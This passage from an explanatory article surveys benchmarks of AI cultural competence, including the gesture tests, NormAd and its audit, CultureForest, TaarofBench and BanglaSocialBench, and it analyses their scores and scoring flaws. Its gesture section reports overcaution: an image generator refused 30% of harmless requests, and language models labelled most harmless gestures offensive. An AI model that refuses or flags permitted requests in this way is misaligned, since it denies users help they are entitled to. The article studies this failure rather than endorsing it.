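On average, models scored 14 points lower at using an idiom than at understanding it. Some of this gap may come from the wrong answer options, which a native speaker picked for the idiom questions and GPT-4.1 wrote for the explanation questions. The differences between models are more informative. Given a sentence for context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B were equally good at identifying an idiom's meaning. When they had to choose the idiom, Claude scored 85% and Llama 63%, where guessing would score 50%. Understanding scores as high as 97% could hide some difference in general skill, but probably not one of 22 points. Llama could apparently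 infer a phrase's meaning from a sentence without knowing the phrase well enough to use it.

The "use" task only tests whether a model can choose between two idioms. Producing a suitable idiom without being given options is presumably harder, and an assistant has no options to choose from when a user asks it to write a warm message in Egyptian Arabic. The idioms may also be slightly dated because they come from a book published in 1949, though Attia and colleagues selected the more familiar ones. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

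### One gesture in different countries

With gestures, a researcher can keep the signal fixed and change only the country. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Crossed fingers, for example, mean good luck in the United States but can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women.

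About five people judged each combination. The researchers counted it as offensive if at least three considered it rude or worse, or if at least one considered it hateful. They recruited judges by region, so an Indonesian might have judged a Vietnamese case.

The researchers then asked image generators for pictures such as a person crossing their fingers in Vietnam. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7% of the offensive requests. Google's Imagen 3 refused 47.7%, but it also refused 30% of the harmless ones, so many of its refusals were indiscriminate. DALL-E 3's refusal rate fell to 4.5% when the requests included a scene, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community gathering, even though the added context should have made the problem more obvious.

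Language models made the opposite mistake. When asked how offensive a gesture was in a particular country, they flagged 63% to 99% of the offensive gesture-country pairs but recognised only 1% to 61% of the harmless ones as harmless. Gemma 2B had both the 99% and the 1% scores, which means it did about as well as a program that always answers "offensive".

All of these prompts name the gesture, but another version gave only its purpose, such as a hand gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. Yerukola and colleagues used ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the United States and offensive in some other countries. DALL-E 3 drew the American gesture that is offensive in the named country 84% of the time, and Imagen 3 did so 61% of the time. Among language models, the rate ranged from 19% for Gemma 2B to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4 at 36%. Because the prompts still named the country,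 they tested whether a model avoids applying American customs elsewhere, rather than whether it can infer the culture.

GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When shown a picture of a gesture and asked to rate how offensive it was in a given country, it flagged 87% of the offensive cases. When asked whether the user could make the gesture there to wish someone luck, it approved offensive gestures 83% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only ten gestures, and a model that tends to answer yes would do badly on it even if it could identify offensive gestures. But travellers are much more likely to ask the second question.

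These models are now old, but newer ones have similar difficulties. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges underestimate culture-specific harm in requests for images when they have no cultural context. They rated the harm 6.92 out of 10 on average without the context and 7.74 with it. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise norms in 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as a gesture or an object. In a Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. Four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for death.

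The prompt names the country, and the model labels each image in a pair as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if both labels are correct. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 25.3% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.2 labeled 22.7%, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

Part of the difficulty is visual, since GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3% and Gemini's rose to 40.8% when the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions. The labels may cause some of the remaining errors, because 64% of the pairs require the model to tell a meaningful behaviour from a neutral one, and that boundary is vague. But vague labels can't explain all of them, because three of the best models did worse on the offensive images than on the meaningful ones. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were 14 to 54 out of 100 on the offensive images and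 58 to 67 on the meaningful ones.

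## Judging acceptable behaviour as context is removed: NormAd

Many norms govern whole actions, such as when to arrive at a dinner or how to accept a gift. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge such actions when given more or less information about the norm. Its dataset, NormAd-ETI, has about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. After each story, the model must say whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

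The model judges every story three times, each time with a different context. In one story, Alice confirms what time she is expected and then arrives ten minutes late:

| Version | What the prompt adds to Alice's story |
|---|---|
| Rule | Plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time |
| Value and country | Respect for the host's time; United Kingdom |
| Country only | United Kingdom |

The correct answer is no. A model given the rule only has to compare Alice's behaviour with it, whereas a model given just the country must first recall British expectations about punctuality. NormAd has no implicit condition, since even the version with the least information names the culture. It tests the third and fourth of the five steps (recalling the norm and deciding whether it applies) but not the inference from cues.

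Rao and colleagues took the norms from the Cultural Atlas, a public online guide to customs around the world, and used GPT-4 to turn its entries into rules, values and stories. They told GPT-4 to leave nationalities and places out of the stories, and not to explain what a character had done wrong. Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked the results.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

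In the original results, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of the stories correctly when given the rule, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged 81.8% correctly. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. The best models fell to between 59% and 63% with the value and country, and to between 51% and 56% with the country alone. People scored 95.6% with the rule and about 90% with the value and country, although the latter figure comes from only 36 stories, 12 each from China, India and South Korea.

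Models did worst on the "neither" stories. Even when given the rule, the stronger models got only 42% of these right, compared with 98% for people. Rao and colleagues suspected that overconfidence and a tendency to agree were the causes.

The best scores have since risen in all three versions, but they still drop sharply when the prompt leaves out the rule. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, audited the test in November 2026 using a corrected release of 2,615 stories. They ran two commercial models and five small open ones:

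| | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| Average of all seven | 78.4% | 61.2% | 54.6% |

Gemini's errors were mostly on the "neither" stories. Given only the country, it got 96% of the "yes" stories and 91% of the "no" stories right, but none of the 797 "neither" stories. A model that answered every "yes" and "no" story correctly but never said "neither" would score 69.5%, not far above Gemini's 65.3%. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that Gemini still misjudges a third of everyday situations abroad, or that GPT-5.6 Luna knows no more about them than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

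### Why a country name can't settle a "neither" story

The designers made each "neither" item by pairing a story with an unrelated rule from a different cultural group of countries. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. Maria neither follows nor breaks it, so the correct answer is "neither".

In the country-only version, the model sees only Maria's story and the word "Peru", without the rule about clothes. Nothing in that prompt makes "neither" the correct answer. A Peruvian reader could reasonably say that greeting and thanking a host is acceptable, or object that Maria came early. GPT-5.6 Luna answered "neither" when it saw the rule, "yes" with the value and country, and "no" with the country alone. The last two answers count as errors, but it's hard to see what a better-informed model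 would have answered with the country alone.

The label describes how the story relates to a particular rule, so it has no basis when the prompt leaves out that rule. Peru doesn't provide one either, because the story's source country is Austria. In the corrected release, the prompt never shows the source country of a "neither" story.

The answer options add to the confusion because the original prompt doesn't explain "neither", which could mean that the rule is irrelevant or that the case is borderline. A model might sensibly answer "neither" in a borderline case and get no credit.

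### Separating applicability from conformity

NormAd's single question combines applicability (whether a norm applies to an action) with conformity (whether the action follows it). The punctuality rule applies to Alice, and she breaks it. The clothing rule doesn't apply to Maria, so she can neither follow nor break it.

Singh and colleagues tested applicability and conformity separately. For applicability, they asked the model only whether the rule, or the country's norms, bore on the character's action. They told it not to judge acceptability and removed the acceptability question from the end of each story. For conformity, they asked the original question but allowed only "yes" or "no", and they scored only the 1,818 stories whose rule applies.

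They scored both with Youden's J, a statistic that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant rules that the model identifies as irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant rules that it identifies as relevant. If a model is right on 80 of 100 stories with an irrelevant rule and 180 of 200 with a relevant one, its sensitivity is 0.8, its specificity is 0.9 and its J is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that calls every rule relevant would be right on about 67% of these stories, but its J would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a J of 1 means no errors, 0 means that the answers carry no information, and a negative value means that they are misleading.

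| | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, average of seven models | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity, average of seven models | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |
| Applicability, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.807 | 0.513 | 0.150 |
| Conformity, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.878 |

Applicability falls almost to chance when the prompt gives only the country, but conformity stays well above chance. Two of the small models, Mistral-7B and Ministral-3B, score slightly below chance on applicability.

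The low J of 0.045 reflects a fault in the test, because the country-only version can't measure how well models judge relevance. It asks whether Peru's norms bear on what Maria did, and the obvious answer is yes, since Peru presumably has norms about visiting people. The scoring still expects "no", because of a clothing rule that the model never saw. Gemini said that the country's norms bore on the action in 93% of all stories, which seems right for stories about meals, visits and gifts. The auditors similarly call the question underdetermined, but they allow that this version may demand real cultural knowledge, and they note that nobody has measured how well people do on it.

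The results for the middle version are harder to dismiss, because the prompt includes a value such as "personal presentation", which gives the model some chance of working out that Maria's punctuality and thanks are irrelevant. Rao and colleagues' 36-story check suggests that people can usually do this. With the original question, Gemini correctly identified only 15% of the "neither" stories in this version. On the separate applicability question it reached a J of 0.513, so it could often identify that the value was irrelevant but rarely answered "neither" to the original question.

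### Small models confuse breaking a rule with escaping it

Asking separately whether a rule applies and whether a story follows it works only if the model makes the two decisions independently. A punctuality rule is as relevant to a guest who comes late as to one who comes on time, so a model should answer "doesn't apply" equally often for stories that break their rule and stories that follow it.

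When given the rule, the two commercial models passed this check, with differences of less than one percentage point. The small models averaged a difference of 37.8 points. Ministral-3B, Gemma-4B and Mistral-7B were each 55 to 60 points more likely to call a rule irrelevant when the character had broken it. In Alice's case, that would mean calling a rule about arriving on time irrelevant to her arriving late. These models seem to call the rule irrelevant because they judge the action unacceptable.

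Singh and colleagues say small models may be unable to represent the distinction, though they call the evidence suggestive. Two of their other results suggest that size alone doesn't explain the differences. The two Qwen models differed by only 6 and 11 points, and the one with the larger difference has 4 billion parameters, fewer than Mistral-7B. When Gemma-4B had to write a short rationale before answering, its difference fell from 56.0 to 15.2 points. The software for the two Gemma runs wasn't identical, but the weights were the same, so Gemma probably represents the distinction to some extent but fails to use it in a one-letter answer.

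Whether a norm applies can also depend on who is acting, which NormAd doesn't test. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models whether norms bind everyone or only members of a particular culture. The typical mistake depended on the format. GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms culture-specific when it had to choose between the two labels. When asked whether a norm was tied to a named country, one country at a time, Llama 4 Maverick extended 33% of the culture-specific norms to a country other than their source. Some of these extensions may be correct, since the culture-specific norms include the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, which Japan shares.

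### Why defining "neither" didn't repair the score

To test whether explaining the "neither" answer would fix the problem, the auditors tried four new versions of the prompt. The first added a vague sentence allowing "neither" whenever a situation wasn't clearly acceptable or unacceptable. The second said that "neither" means the rule or the country's norms don't apply. The third defined all three answers, with "yes" for following the rule and "no" for violating it. The fourth replaced the three answers with four full sentences, each stating whether the context was relevant and whether the action was acceptable.

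These are the average percentages of correct answers over the seven models:

| | Rule: "neither" stories | Rule: other stories | Country only: "neither" stories | Country only: other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 47 | 92 | 5 | 76 |
| Vague permission | 66 | 89 | 19 | 68 |
| "Neither" defined | 80 | 79 | 17 | 70 |
| All answers defined | 73 | 93 | 8 | 75 |
| Four sentences | 94 | 55 | 69 | 36 |

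In the rule version, defining "neither" appears to help a great deal, but the vague sentence, which defines nothing, produces more than half of the gain. Many models apparently improved just because the prompt encouraged them to use the option. They then used it too often, and their accuracy on the other stories fell from 92% to 79%.

Defining all three answers worked much better in the rule version. It raised accuracy on the "neither" stories by 26 points without lowering accuracy on the others. With the definitions, the average J for spotting irrelevant rules was 0.68, slightly above the 0.629 from the separate applicability question. The auditors prefer separate questions, which reveal problems such as the small models' confusion. But a single question with well-defined answers seems adequate for an overall score as long as the model is given the rule.

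No wording helped much in the country-only version. The four sentences raised accuracy on "neither" stories to 69%, but only because models called the context irrelevant more often overall, including in 59% of the stories where it was relevant, which gives a J of 0.10. Even with "neither" defined, the model still has no rule to apply the definition to.

Another fix is to base the neutral case on the same norm as the others. NormViz, the image test in which a plate with four koi is offensive in Japan, takes some of its norms from NormAd. To make a neutral picture, Yerukola and colleagues kept the important object and changed what people do with it. For example, if the norm is against leaving chopsticks standing in food, the neutral picture could show someone reaching for food with them. Annotators from the relevant country labelled each picture and confirmed that both pictures in a pair concerned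 the same norm. A model that knows the norm therefore has a fair chance of labelling the neutral picture correctly, because the picture shows what makes it neutral.

### What remains useful in NormAd

The audit found few problems with the rule version. People agree with its labels, and current models approach human accuracy on it. An assistant needs the skill it tests whenever a user or company states a custom and expects the assistant to follow it.

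The "yes" and "no" stories are still informative in the country-only version, and they reveal differences between models with similar overall scores. On the forced yes-or-no question, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 8% of the violations, GPT-5.6 Luna 40% and Gemma-4B 51%. All three rejected fewer than 6% of the acceptable actions. The common error is therefore to approve of something that local people would find rude. In a group of 22 gift-giving violations from the Latin American part of the dataset, Gemini accepted one, GPT-5.6 Luna 19 and Gemma-4B all 22, though that is too few stories to say much about the region.

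Ministral-3B made the opposite error and rejected 90% of acceptable actions. It would rarely endorse a blunder, but only because it endorses almost nothing.

Even these scores don't measure cultural knowledge alone. GPT-4 was instructed to write rules for actions that are appropriate in one country and inappropriate elsewhere, but many stories don't fit that description. In an Egyptian story, Sarah greets everyone present before she sits down, which would offend few people anywhere. Alice's lateness would annoy hosts well beyond Britain. A model could judge both stories correctly by applying general rules of politeness, without any knowledge of Egypt or Britain.

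### CultureForest: knowing a norm and reasoning with it

*CultureForest*, the 53-country quiz with three answer formats, draws on the same Cultural Atlas but attaches three norms to every question. Researchers can therefore check which norm an answer violates and whether the model had learned that norm.

One question concerns a young Afghan man at a family engagement party in Kabul who wants to greet his female cousin. He should offer things and gesture with his right hand, avoid physical contact with her after an initial handshake, and not wink. In each of the three wrong options, he breaks one of these norms and follows the other two, by holding out his left hand, putting a hand on her shoulder, or winking. In the correct option, he places his right hand over his chest and greets her with a smile. Ruling out every wrong option therefore requires all three norms.

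GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and three people checked each pairing of a norm with an option. In 97.7% of the questions, every option followed and broke exactly the norms it was supposed to.

The three formats give progressively less help. In the first, the model picks one of the four options. In the second, it judges each option separately and must get all four right. In the third, it writes its own answer, and a small model trained for the purpose compares that answer with each of the three norms and marks it as following the norm, violating it or neither. The score runs from −100 to 100.

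| | Picking an option | Judging each option | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 50.6% | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% | 27.3% | 26.8 |

The scores in the first column probably overstate the models' ability. In the Afghan question, the correct option says the man wants his gesture to be "consistent with cultural expectations", while two of the wrong ones say he assumes or believes that his behaviour is fine. A careful reader could find the answer without knowing anything about Afghanistan. The drop to the second column is partly due to stricter marking, as it was in CulturalBench.

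The written answers rarely broke a norm. GPT-5.2's answers followed the strictest norms 66% of the time, violated them 0.5% of the time and did neither 33.5% of the time. *CultureForest* treats the last group as overly cautious and deducts points, which may be unfair to some good answers. Telling the young man to put his hand on his heart and smile is sound advice, but it doesn't mention winking, so the marker may find no evidence on the third norm. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models often recommend rude behaviour.

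To separate knowledge from reasoning, the researchers first tested each norm on its own. They counted a model as knowing a norm if it called the norm true and a reversed version false. They then compared the model's accuracy on questions where it knew at least two of the three norms with its accuracy on the rest. In simplified form:

accuracy = P(knows) × P(correct if it knows) + P(doesn't know) × P(correct if it doesn't)

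A model that knows the norms behind 80% of the questions, and answers 60% of those and 40% of the rest correctly, would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Learning every remaining norm would raise its score only to 60%, so most of its errors would come from failing to use what it knows.

The researchers ran this comparison on the format in which models judge each option. Models did better when they knew the norms, but the ones that knew most weren't always the most accurate. Among the leading models, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate but knew the smallest share of norms. The smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did about equally well whether or not they knew the norms, and knowing them clearly helped only from 4 billion parameters upwards. Every model did better with all three norms in the prompt, but the ranking of the leading models stayed roughly the same. This agrees with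 Huang and Yang's older finding that GPT-4 could state a custom and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The questions whose norms a model knows may also be easier, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. Supplying the norms in the prompt is a stronger test because it changes the information the model has while keeping the question the same.

Models also got some questions right without knowing the norms. In a Ukrainian question, Maksym asks whether friends at a café should greet each other in a particular order. The norm is that no such order exists, and DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly judged his behaviour inappropriate because it clashed with the relaxed scene. But the scene also describes people greeting each other in no clear order, which more or less states the norm. In a Nepali question, a businessperson asks for a lower price after both sides have confirmed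 the deal, and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised this as bad faith, as it would be in most countries. The Afghan question is a better test of whether a model knows the norm, since a hand on a cousin's shoulder looks like kindness to someone who doesn't know it.

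## Offers that are not meant literally: TaarofBench

When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, he still expects his fare. The offer is a courtesy, and the passenger should insist on paying. A visitor can understand the words and still make the mistake of thanking him and leaving without paying.

Iranians call this kind of ritual politeness taarof. It also leads people to refuse a gift they would like, play down a compliment, or keep offering food to a guest who has said no. In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built a test around it called TaarofBench. The model takes part in the conversation and is graded on what it says, whereas in NormAd it judges somebody else's manners.

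The test has 450 short role-plays. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office. The boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The model writes the employee's reply, which should decline the offer at first. The prompt names the country but never mentions taarof, so the model has to recognize that a custom applies, recall it and follow it.

Sadr and colleagues wrote 150 of the scenarios, using 15 academic and cultural references that describe 30 kinds of taarof. GPT-4 then wrote two variations of each, and five native speakers reviewed the whole set.

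About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and asks the CEO, played by the model, to try some. Declining would seem disrespectful, so a model that turns down every drink will get this scenario wrong.

GPT-4 also acts as the LLM judge. It receives the scenario, the model's reply and a written description of the expected behaviour, and answers yes or no. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

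One reply covers only a small part of the ritual. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the full version, in which a guest refuses twice and accepts the third offer. Some TaarofBench scenarios start partway through. In one, a guest has already declined chocolate several times and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now accept. But no scenario follows a conversation from the first refusal to the acceptance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model that declines the coffee would eventually accept it.

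### Models and people in 2025

Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text. The models replied appropriately in 34–42% of the scenarios that call for taarof, but in 76–93% of those where it would be out of place. All five models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published TaarofBench scores for their successors.

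For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. They included 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn the language at home while growing up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians:

| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

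The models did about as well as people who don't know the custom. One non-Iranian answered an insistent host with "Excuse me? I said no!" Even native speakers departed from the expected behaviour in 18% of the scenarios that call for taarof. Presumably Iranians sometimes skip it, so a model that scored 100% would practise taarof more consistently than they do.

Models did best on gifts and worst on making requests and responding to compliments. Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts are easier because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also favours refusing a gift at first, which gives models more examples to learn from.

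### Polite but inappropriate

Many of the wrong replies were polite. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were appropriate by the standards of taarof. So at least 42.8% of the replies were both polite and wrong, or roughly three-quarters of all the wrong ones.

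For example, when a co-worker offers to share lunch, Llama 3 replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." Polite Guard assesses the wording of the reply, which is friendly. The mistake is accepting straight away. A developer who checked only for politeness would miss most such errors.

Models can also give an appropriate reply for a bad reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner and the model should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but its stated reason was that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". The prompt did not identify GPT-4o's character as a man, and the custom of insisting applies to both sexes.

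To see how much gender mattered, Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of one character. GPT-4o replied appropriately to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, so part of the difference may be realistic. But the models' stereotyped explanations suggest that some of their correct answers came from old-fashioned chivalry, which calls for the same behaviour as taarof when a woman tries to pay.

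### What a model could score by always performing taarof

Suppose a model performed taarof in every scenario, and always chose the right form of it. It would get all of the 70% that call for taarof and none of the rest:

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%

The five real models scored between 52.0% and 56.2% overall. Weighting the human results in the same way gives about 85% for native speakers, 68% for heritage speakers and 54% for non-Iranians. A program that cannot tell when taarof is appropriate could therefore score higher than heritage speakers. Even if it performed taarof only as well as native speakers do, it would score 0.7 × 81.8% = 57%, slightly more than any of the models.

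The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses taarof at the right times, and scores for the two kinds of scenario need to be reported separately. The overall scores also don't quite fit the stated split of scenarios. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6% where taarof was called for, so even 93% on the other scenarios would give it 53.5% overall, less than the reported 56.2%.

Youden's J, the statistic from the NormAd audit, is a better summary. Here it is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, so the program that always performs taarof scores 0. If the wrong replies in the second group of scenarios are wrong because they perform taarof, J is how often a model or person performs taarof when they should, minus how often they do so when they shouldn't. Native speakers score 0.73, heritage speakers 0.47 and non-Iranians 0.24.

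### Persian prompts and the words "in Iran"

Translating the scenarios into Persian helped every model. These are the gains, in percentage points, on the scenarios that call for taarof:

| | Gain from Persian prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 |
| Dorna | 11.0 |

DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% with English prompts to 68.6% with Persian ones, above the heritage speakers' score. The English prompts had already named Iran, so the gain did not come from specifying the country. The models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English replies suggested, and Persian prompts elicited this knowledge when naming Iran in English did not.

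Sadr and colleagues also removed "in Iran" from the English prompts. This made little difference to the three larger models, but Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. A sensible model should change its behaviour when the country is removed, because nothing else in an English scenario about a chess class or a cinema points to Iran or gives a reader reason to expect taarof. The drops are therefore not a weakness of the small models. Llama 3 adjusted to the missing country at least to some extent, whereas naming the country had largely not affected the larger models' answers in the first place.

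For the same reason, the version that doesn't name a country measures the model's default behavior and isn't a true implicit condition. On these figures, the larger models' explicit–implicit gap would look close to zero, but only because they did badly even when the prompt named Iran.

### Does training teach taarof or a habit?

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They trained on 345 scenarios and tested on the other 105, keeping all three versions of a scenario in the same group. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good replies. They trained another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely.

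| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 0.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% | 0.37 |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 0.50 |

With DPO, the model came close to native speakers' accuracy in scenarios that call for taarof. The percentages imply that 78 of the 105 test scenarios do, so a program that always performed taarof could score 74.3%, only 2.8 points below the model's overall score of 77.1%.

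However, the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, because that would have lowered its score where taarof is out of place, and both methods raised that score. Before training, Llama 3 seems to have performed taarof about equally often whether or not the situation called for it. After DPO, it did so in about 79% of the situations that called for it and 30% of those that didn't.

The evidence for this is limited, though. Only 27 test scenarios discourage taarof, and these are nine situations in three versions each. After DPO, the model gave just two more correct replies on them. The nine situations may also be unusually hard, since the untrained model got 87% of the comparable training scenarios right.

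Supervised fine-tuning showed clearer signs of memorisation, with scores of 95.0% on the training scenarios and 63.8% on the test scenarios. Sadr and colleagues also got much of its benefit without training, by putting 12 examples in the prompt. Llama 3 then reached 57.6% on the scenarios that call for taarof, almost the same as the 59.0% from fine-tuning.

Some of the successful replies look like habit too. When a friend at a cinema offered to buy the popcorn, the DPO model insisted on paying, saying "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do." The judge accepted the reply because the model had insisted, but the phrase doesn't fit a cinema. The training also failed in some simple cases. When an elderly man offered strawberries, the model with supervised fine-tuning, playing a child, accepted immediately.

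The way Sadr and colleagues divided the scenarios can't show whether the model learned something about modesty and deference in general. The 150 original scenarios cover only 30 kinds of taarof, so a test scenario will often require a rule that the model has already practised, such as declining an offer at first. A harder test would train the model on some kinds of taarof, such as offers and gifts, and test it on another, such as compliments. If the model then played down praise, it would be much more plausible that it had learned something general.

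Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, divided their data differently. They trained models on preferred and discouraged behaviour in 22 Arab countries, and held back certain combinations of country and topic for testing. Because customs differ between these countries, applying the same habit everywhere is less useful to a model. For instance, a model that has learned to advise against alcohol in Saudi Arabia would be too strict if it gave the same advice for Lebanon.

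DPO raised the English score of Jais-adapted-7b, an Arabic-focused model, from 3.41 to 4.33 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness. But its score for general quality rose about as much, from 3.58 to 4.59, so the LLM judge may have been rewarding better answers of any kind. A stricter division of the data doesn't help much if the scores don't distinguish cultural improvement from general improvement.

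Extra training on a culture's language can even make a model worse at telling whether people are following that culture's customs. Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote two scenes for each of 81 Persian customs, including taarof, one in which people follow the custom and one in which they break it. For example, when an elderly aunt enters the room, the younger relatives either stand up or greet her from their seats. The model answers yes or no to whether they acted according to Persian tradition. Half the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

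Six of the seven small models they tested were better at approving correct behaviour than at rejecting violations. The effect of Persian training shows up in a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Dorna2, its Persian-trained version:

| | Approves correct behaviour | Rejects violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% |
| Dorna2 8B | 91% | 30% |

Sakhaeirad and colleagues think the model learned to approve of anything that sounds traditional because Persian texts mostly mention traditions approvingly. They wrote and checked all the scenes themselves, and some may be ambiguous, but ambiguity alone wouldn't explain why one model rejects far fewer violations than the other.

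### When several answers are correct: BanglaSocialBench

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers one particular kind of interaction, while cultural alignment involves much more than politeness conventions. This narrow scope is a good reason not to treat a TaarofBench score as a measure of how well a model knows Iran. It matters less for testing whether models recognise offers that people don't mean, and similar rituals exist outside Iran.

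In Bangladesh, a guest may refuse food out of politeness and expect the host to insist. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) covers this custom in a set of 1,719 questions that native speakers wrote in Bangla. In one, a guest "politely" says, "No, no, I won't eat anything." The correct option is to insist that the guest have just a little. The other options are to offer nothing, offer only water, and be glad that the food won't go to waste.

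This test is easier than TaarofBench because the model only has to recognise the right response, and the word "politely" hints that the refusal isn't sincere. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7% on the 392 questions about social customs, the best of 12 models. GPT-4o scored 86.2%, more than twice its score on the English TaarofBench scenarios that call for taarof. The tests differ in culture, language and format, so it is impossible to say how much of that gap comes from having options to choose from.

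The most original part of the test concerns the word "you", which has three forms in Bangla. Speakers use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for familiar equals or politely towards someone younger, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The model reads a situation, such as an aunt talking affectionately to her young niece, and has to work out the relationship from age, setting and tone to choose a form.

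Often more than one form would be fine. Annotators accepted two forms in 157 of the 590 questions, and a model gets credit for either. This avoids penalising a model for an ordinary variation in usage, but it also makes guessing more successful:

(433/590) × 1/3 + (157/590) × 2/3 = 42.2%

Random guessing scores 42.2%, which is the average of what a model would score by always choosing *apni*, always choosing *tumi* or always choosing *tui*, so the best of these three strategies must score at least 42.2%. As in TaarofBench, a fair assessment would compare models with the best single-answer strategy. The statistics that Sijan and colleagues report imply scores of roughly 60% to 86% on these questions, so the stronger models are probably doing much more than repeating one form.

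When models chose wrongly, most were too formal, using *apni* where *tumi* or *tui* would be natural, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. On TaarofBench, models of about the same generation were instead too direct, which Sadr and colleagues attribute to a Western bias. But a Western bias can't easily explain excessive formality in Bangla. Sijan and colleagues suspect that models are trained mostly on formal Bangla. If so, the shared cause may be that models copy the style most frequent in their training data for the prompt's language, whatever the relationship between the speakers.

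Sijan and colleagues also checked whether models account for cases where two forms are correct. For six models, they could see how much probability the model gave each option. In five of the six, the preferred form typically received almost all the probability, even when the annotators had accepted two forms. The researchers interpret this as a failure to reflect normal variation.

That may be too harsh, because the prompt asks for one letter, and a model could recognize both forms as acceptable but consistently choose the one it rates higher. A better test would ask about each form separately, as the Hard version of CulturalBench does with its answer options. Models struggled on that version with questions that had several right answers, which suggests that Sijan and colleagues' worry is reasonable, even if their probabilities don't establish it.

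## Questions that leave out the country: LocQA

The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" is 911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom and 000 in Australia. The question doesn't name a country, so a model that replies only "911" has assumed one.

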